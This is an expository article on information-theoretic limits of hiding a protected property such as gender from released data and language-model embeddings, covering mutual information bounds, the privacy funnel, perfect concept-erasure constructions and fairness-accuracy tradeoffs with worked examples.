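# Information-theoretic limits on hiding a property from every possible downstream reader

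## What does it mean to hide a property from every reader?

Hiding a property from every downstream reader means publishing data in a form from which nobody can infer that property by any method. The published object may be a table of records, a set of numerical representations that a neural network computes, or a whole trained model. Cryptographers, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have studied versions of this problem, usually under different names. Much of what they know rests on a few facts of information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s.

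Suppose a company has a collection of short professional biographies. It runs each one through a language model and keeps the embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that summarises the text. Outside firms want the embeddings so that they can predict people's professions. The company is happy to allow this, but it doesn't want anyone to work out from an embedding whether its subject is a man or a woman. It cannot know what software the firms, or anyone who gets the files from them, will run in five years.

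Researchers use almost exactly this case as a benchmark. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) transformed embeddings of biographies from BERT, an early Google language model, and then trained new classifiers on the result. The classifiers identified the right profession out of 28 about 74% of the time and the right gender about 56% of the time, which is roughly chance on that data. That is a good result against those classifiers, but the company wants every classifier to do as badly on gender.

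*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical version with an explicit opponent. A data holder releases embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but wants to conceal whether the patient had a chest tube, a sign of past invasive treatment. The opponent may be anyone who obtains the release, may train any kind of model, and already knows the answer for some patients (as a participating hospital would from its own clinical records). The lack of a column marked "chest tube" is therefore no defence, because the opponent can learn from the known cases how a tube shows up in the embeddings.

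### The set-up

A is the hidden property, here gender, and X is the source, the original embedding. Z is the release, the altered embedding that others receive, and Y is the permitted task, here profession. All four are random variables, and each takes a value when a person is picked at random. A reader is any procedure that takes Z and guesses something, whether it is a logistic regression, a large neural network or a person working by hand.

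The holder must make Z from X alone, by a fixed procedure that may include some randomness but never looks up the person's gender. Information theorists write this as a chain, A → X → Z, meaning that A can influence Z only through X. *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues, 2014) assumes the same chain. The holder may still use A when designing the procedure. The method of He and colleagues, for example, needs X-rays with known chest-tube status to fit its transformation, but can then transform new X-rays without that information. One method they compare against breaks the rule. It subtracts from each embedding whatever the protected attributes predict about it, so the holder must know those attributes for every person in the release.

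Perfect hiding then means that Z is statistically independent of A, so seeing the altered embedding does not change the odds that its subject is a woman. Equivalently, the altered embeddings of women and those of men have the same distribution. Engineers tend to aim for this second form. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, look for a projection of the embeddings that makes the two groups indistinguishable. The company could achieve independence by sending out the same blank vector for everybody, but the release also has to be useful. Simai and colleagues therefore look for the release that keeps the most information about X among all those independent of A.

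### Entropy, min-entropy and mutual information

Anything short of perfect hiding calls for a measure of how much gets through. The entropy of A is the average uncertainty about it in bits,

H(A) = Σ p(a) log₂ (1/p(a)),

where the sum runs over the possible values a. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81 bits, since an observer can already half expect the answer.

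Min-entropy is a cruder quantity, log₂ (1/p_max), where p_max is the probability of the most likely value. That probability is also the success rate of the best single guess, so min-entropy measures how hard a value is to guess on the first try. The fair coin again has 1 bit, and the biased one has 0.42. Entropy and min-entropy stay close for coins, but they can differ widely in other cases. If half of all users keep a factory-default password and the other half choose 128 random bits, the password's entropy is about 65 bits, but its min-entropy is 1 bit, because an attacker who tries the default gets in half the time.

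Mutual information is the average drop in entropy that an observation brings:

I(Z;A) = H(A) − H(A|Z),

where H(A|Z) is the uncertainty about A that remains, on average, for someone who has seen Z. Let A be a fair coin and let Z be the report of a friend who calls the result wrongly one time in four. After the report 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain, so I(Z;A) is 0.19 bits, and a listener who simply repeats the friend's call is right 75% of the time. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when Z and A are independent. (A single observation can leave a reader less certain than before. Only the average has to fall or stay put.)

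One reason to start with I(Z;A) rather than another measure is that it gives how much Z can help a reader scored by log loss, the penalty most classifiers are trained to minimize. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the true answer. Makhdoumi and colleagues recall an earlier result that, under this score, the best reader's average improvement from seeing Z is exactly I(Z;A).

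### Why independence defeats readers nobody has built

Let  be some reader's guess at A. The reader computes it from Z, perhaps tossing a few coins along the way, so the chain grows by one link: A → X → Z → Â. The data processing inequality then gives

I(Â;A) ≤ I(Z;A) ≤ I(X;A).

Processing can lose information about A and can never add any. The proof is short. The information that Z and  jointly carry about A splits up in two ways,

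I(Z,Â;A) = I(Z;A) + I(Â;A|Z) = I(Â;A) + I(Z;A|Â).

The term I(Â;A|Z) is zero because, given Z, the guess depends only on the reader's private coin tosses, which are independent of A. The final term, I(Z;A|Â), cannot be negative. The left-hand inequality follows, and the same argument one link earlier in the chain gives the right-hand one.

The proof assumes nothing about the reader's architecture, its training data or when it was built. If I(Z;A) is zero, then I(Â;A) is zero for every reader, so a better classifier would not help recover the property. By contrast, a guarantee that covers only linear classifiers is open to the criticism Simai and colleagues make, that a nonlinear classifier can often recover the property from the same release.

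Requiring that no reader predict gender more accurately than the base rate is weaker than requiring independence. Suppose 90% of people in a profession are men, and a release moves a reader's estimate that a person is a man to 80% for some individuals and 95% for others. The reader has learned something about each person, but the best guess is still "man" every time, so accuracy stays at 90%. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) gives the general form of this example, in which one value keeps at least half the probability whatever the release turns out to be, and accuracy does not change despite the leak. If men and women are equally common, any dependence between gender and the release raises the best reader's accuracy above 50%.

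### From leakage to guessing

Practical releases usually leak a little, and a figure like "0.01 bits" is hard to interpret. If the hidden property has two equally likely values, the leak in bits can be converted into a limit on how accurately any reader can guess the property.

Suppose the release takes the value z, and the reader now gives probability p to "woman". The best guess is the likelier gender, and it is right with probability 1/2 + |p − 1/2|. So the reader's edge over a coin toss is the distance between the new odds and the old ones. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that distance to √(D/2), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new odds from the old, a measure of how far apart two distributions lie. The average of D over all values of the release is the mutual information. And because the square root is a concave function, the average of the roots is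 at most the root of the average. Together these steps give

accuracy ≤ 1/2 + √(I(Z;A)/2),

with I(Z;A) in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (one bit is about 0.69 nats).

For a leak of 0.01 bits, or 0.0069 nats, the ceiling is about 56%, and no reader can do better than that on average. The ceiling is also close to what readers can achieve. For the friend who miscalls one coin in four, it gives 75.6%, against a true figure of 75%. It reaches 100% at about 0.72 bits, so it rules nothing out for larger leaks. Because the ceiling's margin above 50% grows with the square root of the leak, cutting the leak from 0.01 bits to 0.001 lowers the ceiling only to 52%, and reducing the margin tenfold requires reducing the leak a hundredfold.

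Makhdoumi and colleagues prove a more general version by the same steps. If the reader is scored by any loss whose absolute value never exceeds L, such as one that penalizes some mistakes more than others, seeing the release reduces the average loss by at most 2√2 · L · √I(Z;A). For plain accuracy on an even-odds property, this bound is four times looser than the ceiling above. But it covers every bounded loss, so a holder who keeps the mutual information small need not know in advance what the reader is trying to achieve.

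### What an average conceals

Two releases can both leak 0.01 bits about gender but expose people differently. One adds noise evenly, so a reader can guess each person's gender with 56% accuracy and never with more confidence than that. The other sends a blank for 99 people in 100 and states the gender of the hundredth, so in a file of a million people it reveals the gender of 10,000 with certainty.

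Average accuracy also fails to show this. It makes the second release look safer, because a reader who guesses at random on the blanks is right only 50.5% of the time overall. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) discusses this case as "name-and-shame". A mechanism that reveals its input with probability p leaks p times the input's entropy, so it can satisfy any limit on mutual information if p is small enough. Such a limit therefore does not bound how much can be revealed about an individual in the worst case.

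Issa and colleagues take up an older example in which mutual information puts two releases in the wrong order. The secret is a random 64-bit number. The first release publishes the whole number if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise publishes nothing of use. The second always publishes the first nine bits. Measured by mutual information, the first looks slightly safer because it leaks 8.2 bits and the second leaks 9. But an attacker can guess the entire secret one time in eight from the first release and only about one time in 2⁵⁵ from the second, so the second is much safer for a secret like a password. Min-entropy, which tracks the chance of a correct guess, puts the two in the right order.

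A holder who fears rare disasters therefore needs a stricter measure, such as maximal leakage, which tracks how much a release can multiply the chance of guessing any attribute of the source. Mutual information is not a substitute, since *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) cites earlier proofs that no fixed multiple of it is an upper bound on maximal leakage. Each of these measures is zero only when the release is independent of the secret, so they agree on when a property is perfectly hidden, but whether it counts as nearly hidden depends heavily on which measure is used.

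### Shannon's version, and the missing key

The standard of independence comes from Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). Shannon called a cipher perfectly secret if intercepting any coded message leaves an eavesdropper's probabilities for the possible original messages unchanged. For a message that is either yes or no, one fair coin toss is enough. Sender and recipient share the result in advance as their key, and the sender swaps yes and no if the coin came up heads. The eavesdropper then sees yes or no with equal probability, whatever the message. Shannon also showed that the key must contain at least as much entropy as the message, so hiding one bit requires one bit of key.

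In Shannon's problem, the intended recipient has a key and the eavesdropper does not, so the recipient can read a transmission that is noise to the eavesdropper. The company with the biographies can't use a key this way, because every reader gets the same Z and the firm that predicts professions may well be the one curious about gender. Makhdoumi and colleagues make this explicit by treating the analyst as both a legitimate recipient and a possible adversary. Z therefore has to let readers predict profession without letting them infer gender, however long they examine it.

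### Four choices

Whether that can be done, and at what cost, depends on four choices that the phrase "every reader" leaves open.

The holder may want to protect one property or all of them. The company named gender, but a reader might care about religion or something nobody thought to list. Issa and colleagues handle this case by assuming that the adversary wants some function of the source X and that the designer does not know which. The designer then cannot hide every function perfectly and still release anything useful, because a release independent of every function of X is independent of X itself.

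A reader may also have side information W, meaning anything the reader knows that did not come from the release. In Shannon's coin example, the swapped yes or no is independent of the message, but anyone who learns how the coin fell can recover the message immediately. The data processing inequality still holds, because it covers guesses that depend on Z alone, and this guess also depends on W.

Independence also hides the property from readers with unlimited time and computing power, which is a stronger guarantee than most cryptography attempts. The usual standard for encryption requires only that a reader with a realistic amount of time gain a negligible advantage. Some methods for erasing concepts from embeddings are weaker still, since they aim to hide the concept only from linear classifiers.

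Last, the holder may know the joint distribution of A and X or may have only a sample from it. Every quantity defined above depends on that distribution, but the company has only a finite set of biographies. Asoodeh and Calmon (2020), in *Bottleneck Problems*, cite an error for estimates of mutual information that shrinks like log n/√n with n examples. Ignoring constants, the error is about 0.09 for ten thousand biographies, several times larger than the leak of 0.01 bits that the company might be trying to rule out. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes around two million biographies. Guarantees for the transformation itself have the same problem. He et al. prove theirs for the data on which they fitted the transformation, and the proof does not automatically extend to the next patient's X-ray.

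## When can a property be hidden completely, and how much can be kept?

A blank release hides every property perfectly, but a data holder wants a release Z that is independent of the hidden property A and still depends on the source X, meaning I(Z;A) = 0 and I(Z;X) > 0.

Imagine a hospital that employs equal numbers of technicians, doctors and nurses. Women are 20% of the technicians, 50% of the doctors and 80% of the nurses. The source is a person's job and the hidden property is gender. Publishing the jobs would leak information about gender, but the hospital can publish only whether each person is a doctor. Half the doctors are women, and so are half of the technicians and nurses combined, so this release carries no information about gender. It keeps 0.92 of the 1.58 bits in the source.

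### When a useful release exists

The trick works because the three jobs' probability vectors are linearly dependent, which means that some set of weights, not all zero, makes them add up to zero. Each job's vector, P(A|X=x), gives the probabilities of "woman" and "man" for someone who holds that job. It is (0.2, 0.8) for technicians, (0.5, 0.5) for doctors and (0.8, 0.2) for nurses. Adding the technicians' vector to the nurses' and subtracting the doctors' vector twice gives (0, 0).

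For A and X with finitely many values, a useful perfect release exists exactly when the vectors P(A|X=x) are linearly dependent. Rassouli and Gündüz (2017) build on this condition from earlier work in *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation*. *Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy* (2015) calls the condition "weak independence".

The proof is short in both directions. Suppose first that Z hides A but reveals something about X. Then for some value z, the odds of X after seeing z, written q(x), differ from the original odds p(x). Since the holder makes Z from X alone, a reader who sees z gives each value a the probability Σ q(x)P(a|x). Independence requires this to equal the original probability, Σ p(x)P(a|x). Subtracting one from the other gives

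Σ [q(x) − p(x)] · P(a|x) = 0 for every a,

where the sum runs over x. The differences q(x) − p(x) are not all zero, so they are the weights that make the vectors linearly dependent.

Now suppose that weights v(x) with this property exist. Each vector's entries add up to 1, so the weights must add up to zero. For some small t, p + tv and p − tv are therefore both valid distributions for X, and both leave the distribution of A unchanged. The holder can produce them by releasing "plus" with probability 1/2 + t·v(x)/(2p(x)) and "minus" otherwise. A reader who sees "plus" updates the distribution of X from p to p + tv but learns nothing about A.

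Each value of X gives one vector, with as many entries as A has values. Vectors that outnumber their entries are always linearly dependent, so a useful perfect release exists whenever X has more values than A, whatever the distribution. For a two-valued property such as gender, three possible values of X are enough. Two probability vectors are linearly dependent only when they are equal, so a binary X allows no useful perfect release unless it is independent of A, as *Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy* points out.

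### Principal inertia components

Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017), in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*, reach the same condition by splitting the dependence between A and X into components. They assign a numerical score to each value of X and another to each value of A, both scaled to mean zero and variance one, and choose the scores to maximize their correlation. The square of that correlation is the largest principal inertia component. Each later component comes in the same way from the best pair of scores uncorrelated with all the earlier pairs. The number of components is one less than the number of values of A or X, whichever is smaller.

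Calmon and colleagues prove that a useful perfect release exists exactly when X has more values than A or the smallest component is zero. In either case, X has a score whose average is the same for every value of A. In the hospital, that score is 1 for technicians and nurses and −2 for doctors, which averages to zero among the women and also among the men. (A footnote in the paper rules out perfect hiding for every binary A that depends on X. That is a slip, as the hospital shows: X has to be binary too.)

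Their proof turns the score into a two-valued release like the plus-and-minus one above. In the hospital example, the release is "plus" for three in four technicians and nurses and for no doctors. It keeps 0.46 bits, exactly half of what "doctor or not" keeps. The construction proves that a useful release exists, but the one it produces can be far from the best. Calmon and colleagues note that the amount of information it is guaranteed to keep can become arbitrarily small if some value of X is very rare.

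When the smallest component is not zero and perfect hiding is impossible, that component is still an upper limit on the lowest achievable ratio of leaked bits to useful bits. If A is a fair coin and X is a report of it that is wrong one time in four, the only component is 0.25. For ten independent pairs like this, the smallest component is 0.25 to the tenth power, which is less than one in a million. A holder of many records can therefore release information that leaks very little per useful bit.

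### The ceiling

Knowing that a useful release exists doesn't tell the holder how useful it can be. The upper limit comes from splitting the information that Z carries about X and A together in two ways:

I(Z;X,A) = I(Z;X) + I(Z;A|X)

I(Z;X,A) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A).

In the first line, I(Z;A|X) is zero because the holder makes Z from X alone. In the second, I(Z;A) is zero because the hiding is perfect. What remains is

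I(Z;X) = I(Z;X|A) = H(X|A) − H(X|Z,A) ≤ H(X|A).

A perfectly hiding release can keep no more information about X than the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. It reaches this limit when H(X|Z,A) = 0, meaning that X can be rebuilt exactly from the release and A. Simai and colleagues use this condition to train their eraser. A decoder network is trained to reconstruct the original embedding from the altered embedding and the person's true gender, while a penalty pushes the altered embedding towards independence from gender.

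Since H(X|A) equals H(X) − I(X;A), the ceiling lies below the full content of X by exactly the information that X carries about A. For gender this is at most one bit. An embedding worth 100 bits could in principle lose gender completely and keep 99 of them. Looking up A for each person would not raise the ceiling, as Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund (2022), in *Bounds for Privacy-Utility Trade-off with Non-zero Leakage*, show, and allowing a leak of ε bits raises it by only ε. (The whole curve of least leakage for each amount kept is known as the privacy funnel, and perfect hiding is its zero-leakage end.)

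The smallest case that reaches the ceiling has four points. Let X be 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and let A be the half that contains X, {1, 2} or {3, 4}. Let Z be X's position within that half, which is "first" for 1 and 3 and "second" for 2 and 4. Both positions are equally likely in each half, so Z is independent of A. X has 2 bits of entropy, and Z keeps 1 bit of it, which equals the ceiling H(X|A).

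But a release can reach the ceiling and still be useless for a particular task. Let the four points be a female nurse, a female doctor, a male nurse and a male doctor. The release above then reveals whether the person is a nurse or a doctor. A second release could group female nurses with male doctors and female doctors with male nurses. It also keeps 1 bit and hides gender perfectly, but on its own it gives no information about profession. I(Z;X) is the same for both releases, so a high value doesn't guarantee that a release will suit the task.

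### Matching the groups

In *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) extend the four-point release to a general recipe they call a perfect erasure function. They assume that X has finitely many values and that the groups are disjoint, meaning that no value of X occurs among both women and men, so X determines A.

Suppose three kinds of embedding occur among women with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and three other kinds occur among men with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The men's probabilities are a permutation of the women's, so the holder can match each kind found among women with the equally probable kind among men and release only the pair's label. Each label is then equally common among women and men, so the release hides gender perfectly. It also reaches the ceiling, because anyone who knows the person's gender can recover the kind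 of embedding from the label.

Real groups rarely match this exactly. Suppose women and men are equally common and each group has two kinds of embedding, with probabilities (1/2, 1/2) for women and (3/4, 1/4) for men. The ceiling is the average of the two groups' entropies, 1 bit and 0.81 bits, which is about 0.91 bits. No one-to-one matching gives both groups the same distribution, so the holder has to add randomness.

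The recipe for this case starts by fixing a common distribution Q that Z should have in both groups. For each group the holder then needs a coupling, a table of joint probabilities whose rows add up to the group's own distribution and whose columns add up to Q. The information kept about group i is

H(Pᵢ) + H(Q) − H(table),

where Pᵢ is the group's distribution. The first two terms are fixed once Q is, so the best table is the one with the lowest entropy, the minimum entropy coupling. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, but Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use a greedy algorithm that comes within 0.53 bits. Choosing Q is a harder problem with no known formula. They try each group's own distribution and also run Bayesian optimisation, a search method for functions that are expensive to evaluate.

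If Q is the even distribution, (1/2, 1/2), the women's embeddings map onto it one to one and keep their full bit. Among men, the common kind has to cover all of the first release value and half of the second, and the rare kind covers the other half. The table's entries are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, with an entropy of 1.5 bits, so the men keep 0.81 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.31 bits. The average over both groups is 0.66 bits, well below 0.91.

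Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that unequal groups cannot reach the ceiling. But their proof covers only deterministic releases, and a random release with a third value does reach it:

| Source value | Share of its group | Z = 1 | Z = 2 | Z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, first kind | 1/2 | always | never | never |
| Woman, second kind | 1/2 | never | half the time | half the time |
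| Man, common kind | 3/4 | two times in three | one time in three | never |
| Man, rare kind | 1/4 | never | never | always |

In both groups, Z takes its three values with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so it is independent of gender. Within each group, every value of Z comes from only one kind of embedding, so someone who knows Z and the gender can recover X, and the release keeps the full 0.91 bits.

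Zamani and colleagues prove that whenever X determines A, the best perfectly hiding release keeps exactly H(X|A). Each group's values can be represented as segments of a line of length 1, with each segment as long as its value is probable in that group. Each person's release is a point chosen uniformly at random from the segment for their value. In every group the released points are spread evenly over the line, so a point reveals nothing about the group, but the point and the group together identify the person's value. In the example, cutting the line wherever either group has a segment boundary gives the three values in the table. *Extended Functional Representation Lemma* (2024) shows that, in general, a best release needs at most one more value than the number of independent ways to combine the vectors P(A|X=x) to zero. The example has two such ways, so three values suffice.

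A holder who runs the randomized three-valued release twice on the same person may reveal that person's sex. The two outputs may be 2 and 3, a pair only a woman can produce, or 1 and 2, a pair only a man can produce. To prevent this, the holder must draw Z once for each person and reuse it. A deterministic matching doesn't have this problem.

### Experiments on synthetic and real embeddings

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method against the ceiling on synthetic data with known distributions. They placed random points in three dimensions, assigned them to two disjoint groups and sampled 10,000 representations from each group. The groups had matching distributions in two versions, one uniform and one Gaussian, and unequal distributions in the third. They trained one small neural network to guess the group from the release and another to guess which original point the release came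 from, and used the results to estimate I(Z;A) and I(Z;X).

Perfect erasure functions had no measured leakage. They reached the ceiling when the distributions matched but fell short when they didn't, and searching for a better Q recovered only a little of the shortfall. The linear erasers INLP and LEACE kept much of the information in X but leaked the group, while the nonlinear erasers FaRM and KRaM hid the group but lost much of the other information in X. These estimates are lower bounds, since a better classifier might find more information. For perfect erasure functions, however, the leakage can be proved to be zero because the distributions are known.

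The distributions of the real data were unknown. One test removed gender from GloVe vectors, which are older numerical representations of English words. Another removed religion, which had six categories, from embeddings of online comments. These came from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large (labeled GPT-4 embeddings in the paper) and had 3,072 numbers per comment. Measuring I(Z;X) directly was impractical, so the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the original embeddings and measured utility by its squared error. On both datasets, perfect erasure functions leaked less than every other method, at about the same utility as the nonlinear erasers. When the researchers then predicted each comment's toxicity, the predictions depended less on religion and became only slightly less accurate.

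These results are good, but they support a weaker claim than the synthetic ones because the researchers had to estimate each group's distribution from samples, and no theorem then guarantees zero leakage. The evidence for hiding is that particular classifiers failed to detect the property.

### Does X have finitely many values?

Assuming finitely many values is reasonable for a fixed vocabulary, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that English has finitely many words. Embeddings of whole texts are closer to continuous, and the theory changes in two ways for them.

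When A is continuous as well, perfect hiding can be impossible. Rassouli and Gündüz prove that if A and X are jointly Gaussian and correlated, any release made from X alone that is independent of A is also independent of X. Suppose X is body weight and A is blood pressure. When a reader learns something about a person's weight, their predicted distribution for blood pressure is a blurred copy of their new distribution for weight. Gaussian blurring never turns two different distributions into the same one, so any change in the distribution for weight also changes the distribution for blood pressure. The holder can avoid this only by using each person's blood pressure to make the release, for instance by subtracting the weight that blood pressure predicts from the actual weight.

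A property with a few values, such as gender, can still be hidden when X is continuous, but the ceiling on how many bits about X can be kept stops being informative. In another example from Rassouli and Gündüz, X is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for one group and between 0 and 2 for the other. The fractional part of X is independent of the group and carries infinitely many bits about X. Yet if the groups are equally common, estimating X from the fractional part gives a mean squared error of 0.19, compared with 0.27 without any release, and no release that hides the group perfectly does better. A holder of continuous data therefore needs a measure of utility closer to how readers will use the release.

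### Do the groups overlap?

If the groups were disjoint, some classifier could identify gender from the original embedding without error. Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, argues that the groups inevitably overlap in real embeddings, even where classifiers are close to perfectly accurate.

Perfect hiding is possible even with overlap. Every job in the hospital includes both women and men, yet releasing only whether someone is a doctor still hides gender. But overlap can prevent a perfectly hiding release from reaching the upper limit, H(X|A), on how much it keeps. For the hospital, that limit is 1.40 bits, and a perfectly hiding release can keep at most 0.92 bits.

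Rassouli and Gündüz show how to calculate such a maximum. Each value of Z gives the reader new odds for X, and perfect hiding allows only those that leave the odds for A unchanged. These allowed distributions for X form a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. A release keeps the most when it leaves the reader least uncertain about X, and because entropy is concave, the holder need only consider releases that take the reader to a corner. Choosing how often to use each corner is then a linear program, which computers solve routinely. In the hospital example, the two corners are "certainly a doctor" and "technician or nurse with equal odds", and the release uses both. In Rassouli and Gündüz's own example, with two values of A and four of X, the best release keeps 0.906 bits against a ceiling of 1.306.

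Methods for real embeddings usually avoid this calculation and treat the groups as if they were disjoint. Saillenfest first predicts each embedding's group and then applies that group's transformation, which reshapes the group into a standard Gaussian. Saillenfest shows that wrong predictions, which send some embeddings through the wrong transformation, keep the groups from becoming exactly Gaussian. The method therefore no longer guarantees that the groups match each other, which is all that hiding requires. The damage is limited if errors are rare. If the predictor is wrong for 3% of each group and the transformations are otherwise exact, the releases of the two groups differ by at most 6% of their probability, so the best reader of an even-odds property is right at most 53% of the time.

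Simai and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that X consists of A and an independent remainder. For finite data, this means the groups must be permutations of each other. They call the assumption idealised, and in their simulations small departures from it made erasure only slightly worse.

### Does the holder know the distribution?

All these constructions depend on exact probabilities. If the share of women among the hospital's doctors rises from 50% to 55%, "doctor or not" starts to leak gender, even though the hospital hasn't changed how it releases data.

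Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues estimate the distributions by kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on every observed embedding and adds the bumps up. Any error in the estimate carries over to the release. Suppose the men in the three-valued example are split 70/30 but the holder believes the split is 75/25. Then Z equals 3 for 30% of men but only 25% of women, and the best reader guesses gender correctly 52.5% of the time. More generally, if each group's estimate misplaces at most a fraction δ of the probability, no reader can guess a 50/50 property correctly more than 1/2 + δ of the time. An estimated distribution therefore still gives a guarantee if the holder can show that δ is small.

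That is hard to show for embeddings. In the textbook analysis of smooth densities, the error of a kernel estimate from n samples in d dimensions shrinks like n^(−2/(d+4)). With 3,072 dimensions, halving the error would require 2¹⁵³⁸ times as much data. This is a worst case, since real embeddings probably occupy a much smaller region, but the holder would have to prove that they do and use an estimator that exploits this.

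Treating the sample as the whole population doesn't help either. If a file contains 5,000 women and 5,000 men, all with different embeddings, then any one-to-one pairing of women with men, even a random one, is a perfect erasure function for that file. But the pairing doesn't specify how to change a new person's embedding, and a random pairing would scramble professions as badly as the mismatched nurses and doctors did.

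## What does hiding cost when the permitted task is linked to the property?

A perfectly hiding release can keep at most H(X|A) bits about the source. A holder who needs more than that has to let some information about the hidden property through, and will want to let through as little as possible. The privacy funnel is the curve of these minimum leaks. For each level of utility u,

G(u) = the smallest I(Z;A) among releases made from X alone that have I(Z;X) ≥ u.

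The curve ends at u = H(X), where the release reveals X completely and leaks all of I(A;X).

### Two bounds on the leak

The lower bound comes from the same argument as the H(X|A) ceiling. If Z may leak, that argument gives

I(Z;X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A).

The last term is still at most H(X|A), so a release with u bits of utility leaks at least u − H(X|A) bits. Leakage cannot be negative, so the lower bound is max{0, u − H(X|A)}.

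A single release scheme gives an upper bound. The holder publishes X in full for a randomly chosen fraction u/H(X) of people and a blank for everyone else. This keeps u bits on average and leaks the same fraction, u/H(X), of I(A;X), so G(u) is at most u · I(A;X)/H(X). Calmon and colleagues prove both bounds and give cases in which each is exact.

The earlier example has four equally likely people, a female nurse, a female doctor, a male nurse and a male doctor. The source has 2 bits, and gender is one of them. If the holder wants to keep 1.5 bits, the least possible leak lies between 0.5 and 0.75 bits. Publishing the full entry for three people in four leaks 0.75 bits, and a reader who guesses the missing genders is right 87.5% of the time overall. The holder can instead publish everyone's profession, which leaks nothing, and the gender of a random half. This also keeps 1.5 bits but leaks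 only 0.5, the lower bound, and the reader's accuracy falls to 75%.

The upper bound is exact when A determines X. For example, the hidden property might be a person's date of birth and the source their year of birth. Every bit revealed about the year is then also a bit revealed about the date, so the holder can do no better than publish some years and withhold others.

Most cases fall in between. For the hospital with technicians, doctors and nurses, the bounds on leakage at u = 1.25 bits are 0 and 0.15 bits. If the hospital publishes whether each person is a doctor, and the exact job of a random half of them, it keeps 1.25 bits and leaks 0.09 bits. A holder can always mix two releases in this way, so the funnel is a convex curve, and each further bit of utility adds at least as much leakage as the one before.

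*The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard* (2026) shows that no efficient algorithm can find the exact minimum leak in the general case unless P equals NP. Makhdoumi and colleagues, who named the funnel, use a greedy method that starts by publishing X itself. It then repeatedly merges the two published values whose merger reduces the leak most, until another merger would take the utility below u. In the four-person example, it can merge the two nurses and stop, leaving "nurse", "female doctor" and "male doctor". This release is optimal, keeping 1.5 bits and leaking 0.5, but it exposes the gender of every doctor with certainty.

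### When readers want one particular thing

The funnel treats every bit about X as equally useful, but a firm that wants to predict professions cares only about the bits about profession. If men and women tend to hold different jobs, those may be the bits that the holder has to remove to hide gender.

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) gives a lower bound on prediction error when the task and the hidden property each have two values. Every prediction made from a release that perfectly hides the property is independent of it, a condition fairness researchers call demographic parity. Under this condition, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates, where a group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the true answer is yes.

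The proof needs only counting. Let b₀ and b₁ be the two base rates, and let q be the share of people for whom the reader predicts yes. Independence makes q the same in both groups. In a group where the truth is yes for a share b₀ and the prediction is yes for a share q, the two must disagree for at least |b₀ − q| of the people. The same holds in the other group, so

error₀ + error₁ ≥ |b₀ − q| + |b₁ − q| ≥ |b₀ − b₁|.

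The argument holds however the reader makes its predictions. It would apply even to a reader who knew everyone's true profession and gender but had to make predictions independent of gender.

Now suppose a clinic employs equal numbers of women and men, 90% of the women are nurses, and 90% of the men are doctors. The source reveals both profession and gender, so a reader can identify every profession correctly. If the release has to hide gender, the error rates for women and men must add up to at least 0.8, the difference between the share of nurses among women (90%) and among men (10%). The groups are equally large, so the average error is at least 40%, and accuracy drops from 100% to at most 60%.

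A simple rule lets a reader get 60% of professions right. The clinic publishes the true profession of every male nurse, every female doctor and a random one in nine of everyone else, and leaves the rest blank. Among the women, 10% are then labeled "nurse", 10% are labeled "doctor" and 80% are blank. The percentages are the same for the men, so the release is independent of gender. The reader is right about the 20% of people with a label and about half of the 80% without one, since the blanks are half nurses and half doctors, which gives 20% + 40% = 60%.

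The theorem does not determine how the errors are divided between the groups. A reader who tosses a coin for each blank is wrong about 40% of the women and 40% of the men. A reader who always fills in "nurse" is wrong about none of the women and 80% of the men. The two error rates add up to 0.8 in both cases. Zhao and Gordon point out that overall accuracy can therefore be high when one group is small. If men were only 10% of the staff, always filling in "nurse" would be right 92% of the time overall but still wrong about 80% of the men.

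### Paying for accuracy with leakage

Zhao and Gordon also cover predictions that are only roughly independent of the property. If g is the gap between the two groups in how often the reader predicts yes, the reader's error rates on the two groups add up to at least the base-rate difference minus g.

In the clinic, this caps accuracy on profession at 60% plus g/2. Anyone who sees the predictions can use them to guess gender with an accuracy of 50% plus g/2. So every point of accuracy on profession above 60% lets them guess gender at least one point more accurately. If a reader predicts profession with 80% accuracy, others can use those predictions to guess gender with at least 70% accuracy.

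The theorem gives a minimum, and a real predictor may be well above it for other reasons. Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network on records from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31% of the men and 11% of the women. During training, a second network tried to recover gender from the first network's last hidden layer, and the first was penalized when this succeeded. The researchers varied the weight of the penalty:

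| Weight of the penalty | Gap between groups | Sum of error rates | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.189 | 0.275 | 15.7% |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 | 16.2% |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 16.6% |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 20.1% |

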